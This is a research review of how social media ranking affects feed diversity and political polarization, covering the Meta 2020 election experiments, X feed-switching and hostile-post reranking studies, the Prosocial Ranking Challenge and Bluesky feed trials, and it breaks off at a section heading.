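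A fall in entropy doesn't show whether users or the recommendation system caused it. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) reports simulations in which users' positive reactions affected diversity more than switching recommendation systems did. Entropy also doesn't necessarily have anything to do with politics. It falls sharply when a feed turns from cooking and sport to nothing but evenly balanced political debate, but it doesn't fall if politics stays at a steady 10% of the feed, all of it from one party.

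*PersonaAct* (2026) tried to measure both how narrow a feed becomes and how hard it is to escape a filter bubble. Researchers ran AI agents with different personas on three Chinese apps, Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou, which together have more than 1.8 billion monthly users. On Bilibili, the variety of recommended videos declined as new accounts interacted with the app. The researchers then compared each simulated user with itself in successive phases to score how easily it could leave an established pattern. One persona scored 0.27 on Bilibili, 0.24 on Kuaishou and 0.11 on Douyin, which means it had the most difficulty leaving its pattern on Douyin. The scores also varied with the persona's behaviour.

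Any personalization would produce some of the decline in variety on Bilibili. The app has no data on a new user's interests, so it starts with a broad mix of content, and variety will almost inevitably fall once recommendations reflect what the user likes. A stronger test would check whether the feed becomes narrower than one matched to the user's stated interests.

In their TikTok audit, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the political videos recommended to their accounts with an estimate of what the accounts would have seen if recommendations had depended only on public signs of popularity, such as views, likes and a channel's followers. They found a Republican skew beyond this baseline. The skew came mainly from anti-Democratic videos, so it made the feeds of Democratic-trained accounts less like bubbles.

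### The sceptical review and the people it could miss

The Reuters Institute concluded in its 2022 review that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. It estimated that 6 to 8% of the British public get their online news only from partisan sources on one side. In a seven-country survey from 2020, the United States was the only country where the figure exceeded 10%. About a quarter of British internet users read no online news in a typical week, so indifference to online news is much more common there than being in an echo chamber.

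The review also found that people who use search engines and social media generally get slightly more varied news than people who don't, probably because they otherwise use so few sources. The median Briton used only one online news source a week, so an unfamiliar site in search results or an article in a social media feed adds variety.

This review and the studies that find narrowing disagree in large part because they count different things. The Reuters Institute defines an echo chamber as covering all the media a person uses, but a platform can narrow its own feed for someone who gets varied news elsewhere. The review's evidence is also mostly about which news outlets people use. As the review acknowledges, tracking software struggles to record what happens inside apps, where people watch short videos.

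Asking people directly doesn't solve this, because their answers record impressions of a feed and not its contents. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) reports a survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. Respondents rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". The largest group was younger people who knew a lot about how the feed worked but also reported a strong preference for agreeable content. The researchers had to drop their questions on exposure to echo chambers because the answers were too inconsistent. They also recruited through social media, and only 451 of the 6,625 people who opened the survey finished it, so the results can't show how common these attitudes are among Romanians.

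Averages can hide small groups, which is a more serious problem for the sceptics. If 1% of users have feeds that are 95% conservative and everyone else's are 50% conservative, the average is 50.45%. A study could measure that average accurately and still conclude that nothing was wrong.

There is evidence of this on YouTube. In Hosseinmardi's earlier study, the far-right group made up about 0.05% of users in 2019 but 0.30% of viewing time, so its members watched roughly six times as much as the average user. An earlier draft, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, described a small but growing echo chamber, even though political news made up only 11% of viewing and mostly came from mainstream sources. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, and 0.05% of them would be 125,000 people. A group that size is far too small to change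 a national average but large enough to sustain a political movement or harass a public official.

Ordinary samples barely include such people. Of the 12,969 viewing histories with news in the 2024 study, only 17 fell into the group with the heaviest far-right viewing, so a random sample of a thousand would contain one or two. Hosseinmardi and colleagues included all 17 and weighted the results to match the whole panel. For these viewers too, the recommendations were more moderate than their own choices. The sceptics' averages therefore missed a small and very one-sided audience on YouTube, but the best available test does not show that the recommendations made it one-sided.

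## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

Exposure records can show how one-sided a feed is, but not how it affects the person reading it. The largest body of randomized evidence on these effects comes from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Around the presidential election, Meta altered the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users, who then answered surveys about politics. Results published from July 2023 onward showed that the alterations changed what users saw a good deal but hardly changed their measured attitudes.

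### Who designed, ran and paid for the studies

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the project and chose 15 colleagues. Facebook (2020), which renamed itself Meta a year later, promised in its announcement of the project not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions. The academics proposed the designs, and Meta could reject one only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta's staff changed the feeds and handled the platform data, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, worked on the surveys. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company.

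Participants gave informed consent and could withdraw. The teams registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before they had the data, which made it hard to drop an unwelcome result quietly. Meta could check papers for confidential or personal information but could not block their publication, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text.

The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other researchers should copy the arrangement. The academics had refused to become temporary Meta employees, so they never held the raw data, though they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it. Meta also wouldn't let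 them design new kinds of feed to test.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but probably not volunteer information. Meta refused to give one team individual-level data on who was connected to whom, but after *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He concluded in his published commentary that "independence by permission is not independent at all", Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reported.

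Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to be the least likely to show large effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the order doesn't prove that Meta was acting strategically, but it did give the company favourable early headlines. Meta influenced which questions got answered, though none of this suggests that the published numbers are wrong. Outsiders can't fill the gaps themselves. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* contrasts this with the drug, tobacco and food industries, where academics can often generate their own data.

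### Three changes to the feed

Three experiments altered people's feeds for about three months, starting in late September 2020. Guess and colleagues moved some of their roughly 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram participants to a chronological feed. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and another team removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics. They demoted even nonpolitical posts from those sources, because politics and news make up only a small part of most feeds.

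The table gives the results for Facebook. The exposure figures for the chronological and no-reshares feeds come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

| | Ordinary ranked feed | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Content from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
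| Time on Facebook | (baseline) | Substantially less | About 5% less | No significant change |
| Affective polarization | (baseline) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

These shares cover posts on every subject. For political posts alone, the chronological feed showed more from like-minded sources, as Messing pointed out in his defence of Facebook's ranking.

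The chronological feed raised the share of content from sources that Facebook considered untrustworthy by more than two-thirds, but cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. If false stories polarize people and civility calms them, these effects could have cancelled out, and the experiment can't separate them. Participants shifted some of the time they saved to other apps. Iyer reports an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study.

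Removing reshared posts from participants' feeds reduced the amount of political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. It also left them knowing less about current events, although Guess and colleagues were unsure whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Guess suggests that people learn from reshared content on balance because more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

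Nyhan and colleagues produced the largest change in whose posts people saw. On a typical day, a participant with the ordinary feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the altered feed, the figures were 255 and 92. Politically mixed sources filled more of the gap than opposing ones did. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that still reached them, which partly offset the change. The researchers detected no effect on any of their eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and none was significant.

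### What the confidence intervals rule out

A result of "no measurable effect" is compatible with a range of small effects, which researchers report as a confidence interval. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on all eight measures.

Suppose the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other has a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would then be 3.6 points, so a voter with a gap of 50 might have ended up anywhere between 46.4 and 53.6. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero, which would be less than one point. The largest, 0.056, went against the usual theory because people who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more loyal to their own side in their votes and their ratings of candidates. It was not statistically significant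 after correction for the number of tests.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarization among Americans has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would equal nearly six years of growth at that rate. The experiments therefore rule out that one change to Facebook's feed would quickly have calmed American politics, but they don't rule out effects that would matter if they lasted.

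Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first four papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. *Science*, which had published three of them, objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and told Hendrix that nobody serious had blamed social media alone.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram altogether

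Rearranging the feed may be too mild a change, since people still spend their time on Facebook. Allcott and colleagues tested a stronger one by paying people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivation. Over the remaining five weeks, the first group's daily use was about 83% lower than the second group's.

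Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.062 to almost exactly zero. This result was barely significant on its own, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the false positives that occur by chance when researchers test many outcomes. The data are consistent with no effect and with a reduction equal to about three years of the national trend. The results for Instagram were similar. For polarization on issues such as immigration and policing, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

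An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had reduced issue polarization by 0.10. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have seen so much politics elsewhere during the 2020 campaign that leaving one platform made little difference, or that the two experiments asked about different issues.

Leaving Facebook reduced Trump's net vote by an estimated amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, narrowly missing the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the effect is real, access to Facebook helped Trump slightly, but the experiment can't show whether ranking, advertising or friends' posts were responsible. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

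People who deactivated Facebook or Instagram took part in politics less, mostly because they posted and signed petitions online less often. Turnout barely changed, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. People who deactivated Facebook knew less about recent news but may also have believed less misinformation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that deactivation improved mood slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

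Coordinated networks of deceptive accounts reached at least 37 million American Facebook users during the election, about 15% of active adults, according to a later paper's abstract in NYU CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study*. Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, and accounts outside those three helped by resharing their posts. Resharing also spread the news that kept people informed.

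### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

The sharpest dispute is over changes Meta made to its ordinary feed while academics were studying it. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

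In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets. They found that the untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. They attribute a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds to the emergency measures.

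A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would make up 5.9% of the ranked one. If the emergency measures had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 7.8% without them. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election, or larger, because a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their percentages don't combine exactly.

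Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system changed during the experiment. Unlike the academics, Meta did not have to register its plans in advance, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could temporarily improve its feed whenever it knows researchers are watching.

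The objection is weaker against the results on attitudes. In the experiments on reshared and like-minded posts, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures affected both. The deactivation period ended on 3 November, just as the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found began, so measures that Meta took after the vote can hardly explain why staying off Facebook had so little effect. The doubt remains for the chronological feed experiment. If Facebook's normal ranking shows more false stories than participants saw that autumn, replacing it with a chronological feed at another time might do more to reduce polarization.

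### Three months after years of use

Critics also say that three months was too short, and that a bitter presidential campaign was a poor time to test whether attitudes soften. Wagner told Hendrix that the experiments would ideally have started almost two years before the election.

The national trend supports them. If Facebook's feed had caused the entire yearly rise of 0.021 standard deviations in affective polarization, at a steady pace, three months would account for about 0.005. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that the smallest effect they could detect was 0.019, nearly four times as large. The experiment could therefore have missed the effect even if the feed had caused the whole rise, unless changing the feed also reversed some of the increase from earlier years.

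There is little reason to expect that switching off a ranked feed would reverse its past effects. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such experiments to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. The users would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, people who became more partisan through years of ranked feeds may stay that way on a chronological feed. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues fits this argument, since switching ranking on changed opinions but switching it off did not.

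Nyhan and colleagues accept that they could not measure the effects of earlier use. If past use had made people resistant to change, newer Facebook users should have responded more, but they found no sign that the effect depended on how long participants had been on Facebook. However, newer users may already have spent years on other ranked feeds. The researchers also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and say that an increase might do more harm than a reduction does good.

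### Effects on individuals and on a whole society

A longer experiment on the same design would still miss anything that ranking does to everyone at once. Let D be the effect of a person's own feed on her polarization, and C the effect of living in a country where nearly everyone else has a ranked feed. C would include politicians who write angrier posts because these spread further, publishers who choose stories for the same reason, and friends who repeat what they read. The experiment compares these two groups:

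ordinary feed: D + C

altered feed: C

Subtracting one from the other leaves D, whatever the size of C. Facebook expected participants to make up about 0.1% of eligible voters, far too few to give any candidate or newspaper a reason to change. As in Twitter's experiment, people in different groups also influence one another, which can distort even the estimate of D.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Facebook in which the indirect effect was much larger than the direct one. Some American users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and another 280,000 through its influence on those users' friends. Comparing individual users alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

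C could also have the opposite sign, because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, reactions elsewhere in a society can dampen or even reverse an effect on individuals. So the gap in the evidence does not show that ranking has polarized the United States. The experiments are evidence against the most familiar claim, that the feed makes its own reader more partisan within a few months. They provide much less evidence about whether feeds have made political debate angrier for everyone, including people who never use Facebook.

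Simulation is one way to study the collective effect. When Pisani and colleagues gave every user in their model of Italian Twitter a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of those accounts overlapped more, in every month simulated. Retweeting fell modestly. By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues recorded feeds on X and found that partisans' feeds differed slightly more in chronological order, although that comparison covers what people saw, not what they retweeted. The model also keeps the posts of politicians and news outlets fixed, so it leaves out any change in what they would write for a different feed, which may be the largest part of the collective effect.

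## Experiments run without the platform's help

The Meta experiments depended on the company, which kept the raw data and could refuse a design. Independent researchers can't change a platform's software, but they can pay people to switch a setting or use a browser extension to reorder posts before they appear on screen. Experiments using each method have found political effects that the Meta experiments did not.

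### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment using the two feeds that X offered in 2023, a ranked one under the "For you" tab and a chronological one under "Following". The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and each was randomly assigned to one of the feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for a final survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last one.

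Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created four groups:

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Chronological to ranked (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Ranked to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
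| Considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, moving to the ranked one raised the share of Republican-leaning priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and made them view Ukraine's president less favourably. They ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither move significantly changed partisanship or affective polarization.

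The positive result comes from the 1,206 people in the first two columns. A difference of 5.5 points among the 580 who switched amounts to about 32 people. The researchers asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities only in the final survey, so they could compare groups but not measure how individuals' views changed. But they had asked about party loyalty at the start, and the results were similar when they adjusted for it and other traits. Combining the questions into one index also reduces the risk that they found an effect only because they tested many outcomes.

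Another apparent weakness is that the researchers relied mostly on participants' word that they had used the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those who installed an extension that recorded the setting, the figure was 89%. False reports would not affect the main results, which compare people by the feed they were randomly assigned, regardless of which one they used. If people switched back to their old feed, the groups would be more alike, which would tend to hide an effect.

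The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### What the ranked feed showed, and whom people followed

In the extension's recordings, news outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3% under ranking, and entertainment accounts' share from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Ranking cut the shares of liberal and conservative news outlets by similar proportions, but liberal outlets lost more space because they had more to begin with.

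Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed has a lasting influence because it introduces people to accounts they then follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one ended up with a larger share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no larger share of liberal activists. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

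New follows also affect the chronological feed. At the end of the study, people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds too. The share was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who turned ranking off at that point would therefore still see much of what it had introduced.

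This explanation is plausible, and the change in follows did result from random assignment. That doesn't prove the new follows changed anyone's opinions, because people may have followed conservative activists after the feed had already persuaded them. No one in the experiment moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back, which would have directly tested whether the new opinions last. The evidence on follows comes from 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and even fewer recorded their feeds at the end.

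### Why turning ranking off did nothing

Two effects may differ only by chance even when one is statistically significant and the other is not. The article's methods section mentions a test of whether the two effects are equal and opposite, but the result is in the supplement. The published figures are enough for a rough version of that test. If turning ranking off undid what turning it on had done, the two effects on the combined index would add up to zero. They were 0.124 and 0.017, both in the conservative direction, and add up to 0.141. The standard error of that sum, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 0.049. If the true sum were zero, chance would produce a result this far from it, nearly three standard errors, in fewer than one in 200 experiments.

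The asymmetry is probably real for political opinion overall, but the evidence is weaker for individual questions. On the Trump investigations, for example, the effects were +5.5 and −1.0 points, and chance would produce a mismatch at least that large about one time in ten.

Even if the asymmetry is real, it may come from differences between the people who started on each feed. Switching was assigned at random, but participants had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues weighted the answers so that the two groups matched on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. For example, someone who chooses the chronological feed may want more control over what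 she reads, and may react differently to losing it.

These people had probably used the ranked feed before, because it was the default. If first exposure has a lasting effect, some of them should already have been affected when the experiment began. X's ranking might have changed since they last used it, or they might have stopped using it before it had much effect. Either way, the experiment measured the effect of returning to the ranked feed for at least some participants, and we can't assume that newcomers to X would respond the same way.

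A simpler explanation is that the two moves changed the feed differently. In the recordings made at the end, turning ranking on increased the share of conservative posts by 0.35 standard deviations. Turning it off brought back posts from news outlets and reduced those from liberal activists, but did not significantly change the share of conservative posts. If conservative posts caused the shift in opinion, there was little reason to expect that turning ranking off would reverse it.

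Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives a less political explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks X promoted whatever drew the most attention, which happened to be conservative, and that the same kind of ranking might favour other views in another country. Posts in the ranked feed did average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate preference for conservative posts, since participants would have seen the same posts either way.

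### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed mainly the amount of political hostility. Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed on X and sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

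The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three. In one part, which 727 people completed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Control groups in both parts saw X's usual ranking.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
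|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while reading (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they probably faded quickly. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

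Two results in opposite directions are more convincing than one, but both confidence intervals come close to zero. It is also puzzling that removing nearly all the hostile posts had about the same effect as adding a quarter more of them. The added posts may have been more potent because they always attacked the reader's opponents, or chance may have made one effect look too large or the other too small.

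The results show that hostile posts on X can make people colder toward the other party. They don't show that ranking causes this, because the control group used the ranked feed and no group used a chronological one. A chronological feed would also have contained hostile posts, which helps explain why turning ranking on could leave affective polarization unchanged in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. In their recordings, ranking increased the political share of the feed only from about 47% to 50%, a far smaller change than removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts.

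Participants also had to use X in a desktop browser, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be political. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, points out that nobody knows how long the effects last or whether they influence voting.

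The extension had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

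Liu and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that short exposure to slanted YouTube recommendations had little effect on polarization, but the difference in what people watched may have been small. Someone who picked eight videos at random would see about six that matched their politics in the slanted version and four in the balanced one. Piccardi and colleagues' extension, by contrast, moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each person's feed for a week. A video that matches the viewer's politics may also be calm, and a balanced set may include several that insult the other side. The YouTube result is good evidence against rapid radicalization by one-sided recommendations, but weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) places it among laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not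 carry over to ordinary use.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test. They held a competition for ranking systems that might improve public discourse, chose three entries and added two systems of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five systems to a participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left the feeds unchanged. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

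The table gives the effects in standard deviations, except for time on X.

| Ranking system | What it did | Affective polarization | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
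| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised compassionate or reasoned posts only | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

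\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

All five systems reduced polarization in the sample, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant, and the data can't show which system works best. Of the two bridging systems, the one that lowered hostile posts as well as raising kind ones had the larger effect. Lowering hostile posts may therefore matter more than raising kind ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news, so it can't have reduced polarization by making them better informed, at least by the surveys' measure.

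Stray and colleagues emphasize that the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, which they equate to two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The result is firmer for their planned index, which also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The index fell by only about 1.3 years' worth of polarization, based on the yearly rise of 0.021 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues cite.

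They also compare the 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party. In the Challenge, about half of the fall in polarization came from people cooling toward their own party. Neither half was statistically significant on its own. Anyone who wants people to dislike their opponents less, without cooling toward their allies, will find the result less encouraging than the headline figure.

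Because the Challenge had ten main outcomes, a strict correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The reduction in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold, but the worsening of user experience would. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that people may have had a worse experience because news about the other side is depressing, or because nobody had tested the systems on users first. The title's claim about engagement is fair but needs qualification. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. Across all three, they spent about 2% less time, a drop that was not significant at the 5% level. Adopting such a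 system might therefore reduce engagement on Facebook but not on X.

The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants averaged less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms. Stray and colleagues also expect politicians and journalists to write less divisive posts if ranking stops rewarding division. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. People who want attention might instead learn to make hostile posts look constructive.

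The study also cannot show that the systems work equally well on every platform. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. When the sample also included people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the fall was 0.027, the same as for everyone. These results are too imprecise to show whether the effect depended on X.

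### Building feeds on Bluesky

A browser extension has to work with a feed that the platform has already selected, but Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build whole feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers there recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was designed to show a more diverse mix, and one was chronological.

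Northwestern IPR reports, from an analysis of about 20 million posts, that the engagement feed amplified contentious posts, with more moral outrage and politics. People on the other two feeds saw less of this and still had a good experience. This is strong evidence about what rewarding engagement does to a feed, because the researchers wrote the ranking rules and knew exactly how the rules differed. The experiment can't show how closely their engagement feed resembles X's and Meta's.

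Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. Its users will be volunteers, so the project will provide better evidence of whether people want such feeds than of whether the feeds change them.

### How the null and positive results fit together

The results from X and Meta disagree less when we compare the same change of feed. Moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. On X, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, but the Meta experiments did not test that change.

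The experiments also measured different attitudes. Opinions about a current criminal investigation or a foreign leader may change within weeks, while most people have felt loyal to a party for years. Turning on X's ranking moved opinions on such current topics by 0.12 standard deviations, but its estimated effect on partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004. The second estimate rules out an effect much larger than 0.04, but not one as small as the Challenge's 0.027.

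A small statistical difference can determine whether a result counts as null. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the effect of leaving Facebook was slightly larger than the Challenge's, and neither would be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Saying that only one of them found an effect exaggerates the difference between them.

Low precision can't explain every null result, though. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, their study was precise enough to detect an effect smaller than the Challenge's. The more likely explanation for their null result is that they changed whose posts people saw, while Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile the posts were. Quattrociocchi draws this distinction in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain, and it fits most of the evidence. Friends who share a user's politics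 mostly post about other things, so seeing fewer of their posts need not improve the user's view of the other party.

One Meta result fits less well, because Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content without reducing polarization. The extra untrustworthy material in that feed may be one reason. Another could be that ordinary rudeness does less harm than posts that treat the other party as an enemy. Repeating the hostile-post experiment on Facebook would help test this, because it would change only the kind of post and keep the platform the same.

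The platform probably matters too. Politics and news make up a small part of most Facebook feeds but about half of the posts recorded on X in 2023, so the same percentage change in political content affects many more posts on X. Changes to Facebook feeds can still affect users, though. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Levy in which people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other political side, and the gap in their warmth toward the two parties narrowed by about one point.

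If ranking influences people most when they are first deciding whom to follow, all of these experiments missed much of its effect, because their participants already used the platforms.

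## How platforms reduce visibility without removing a post

Audits and experiments that compare whole feeds can miss the demotion of particular posts or accounts, though platforms demote posts on a very large scale. In July 2021, Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million pieces that fact-checkers had debunked. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, quotes these figures to show how much moderation happens without removal.

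### What followers and strangers see

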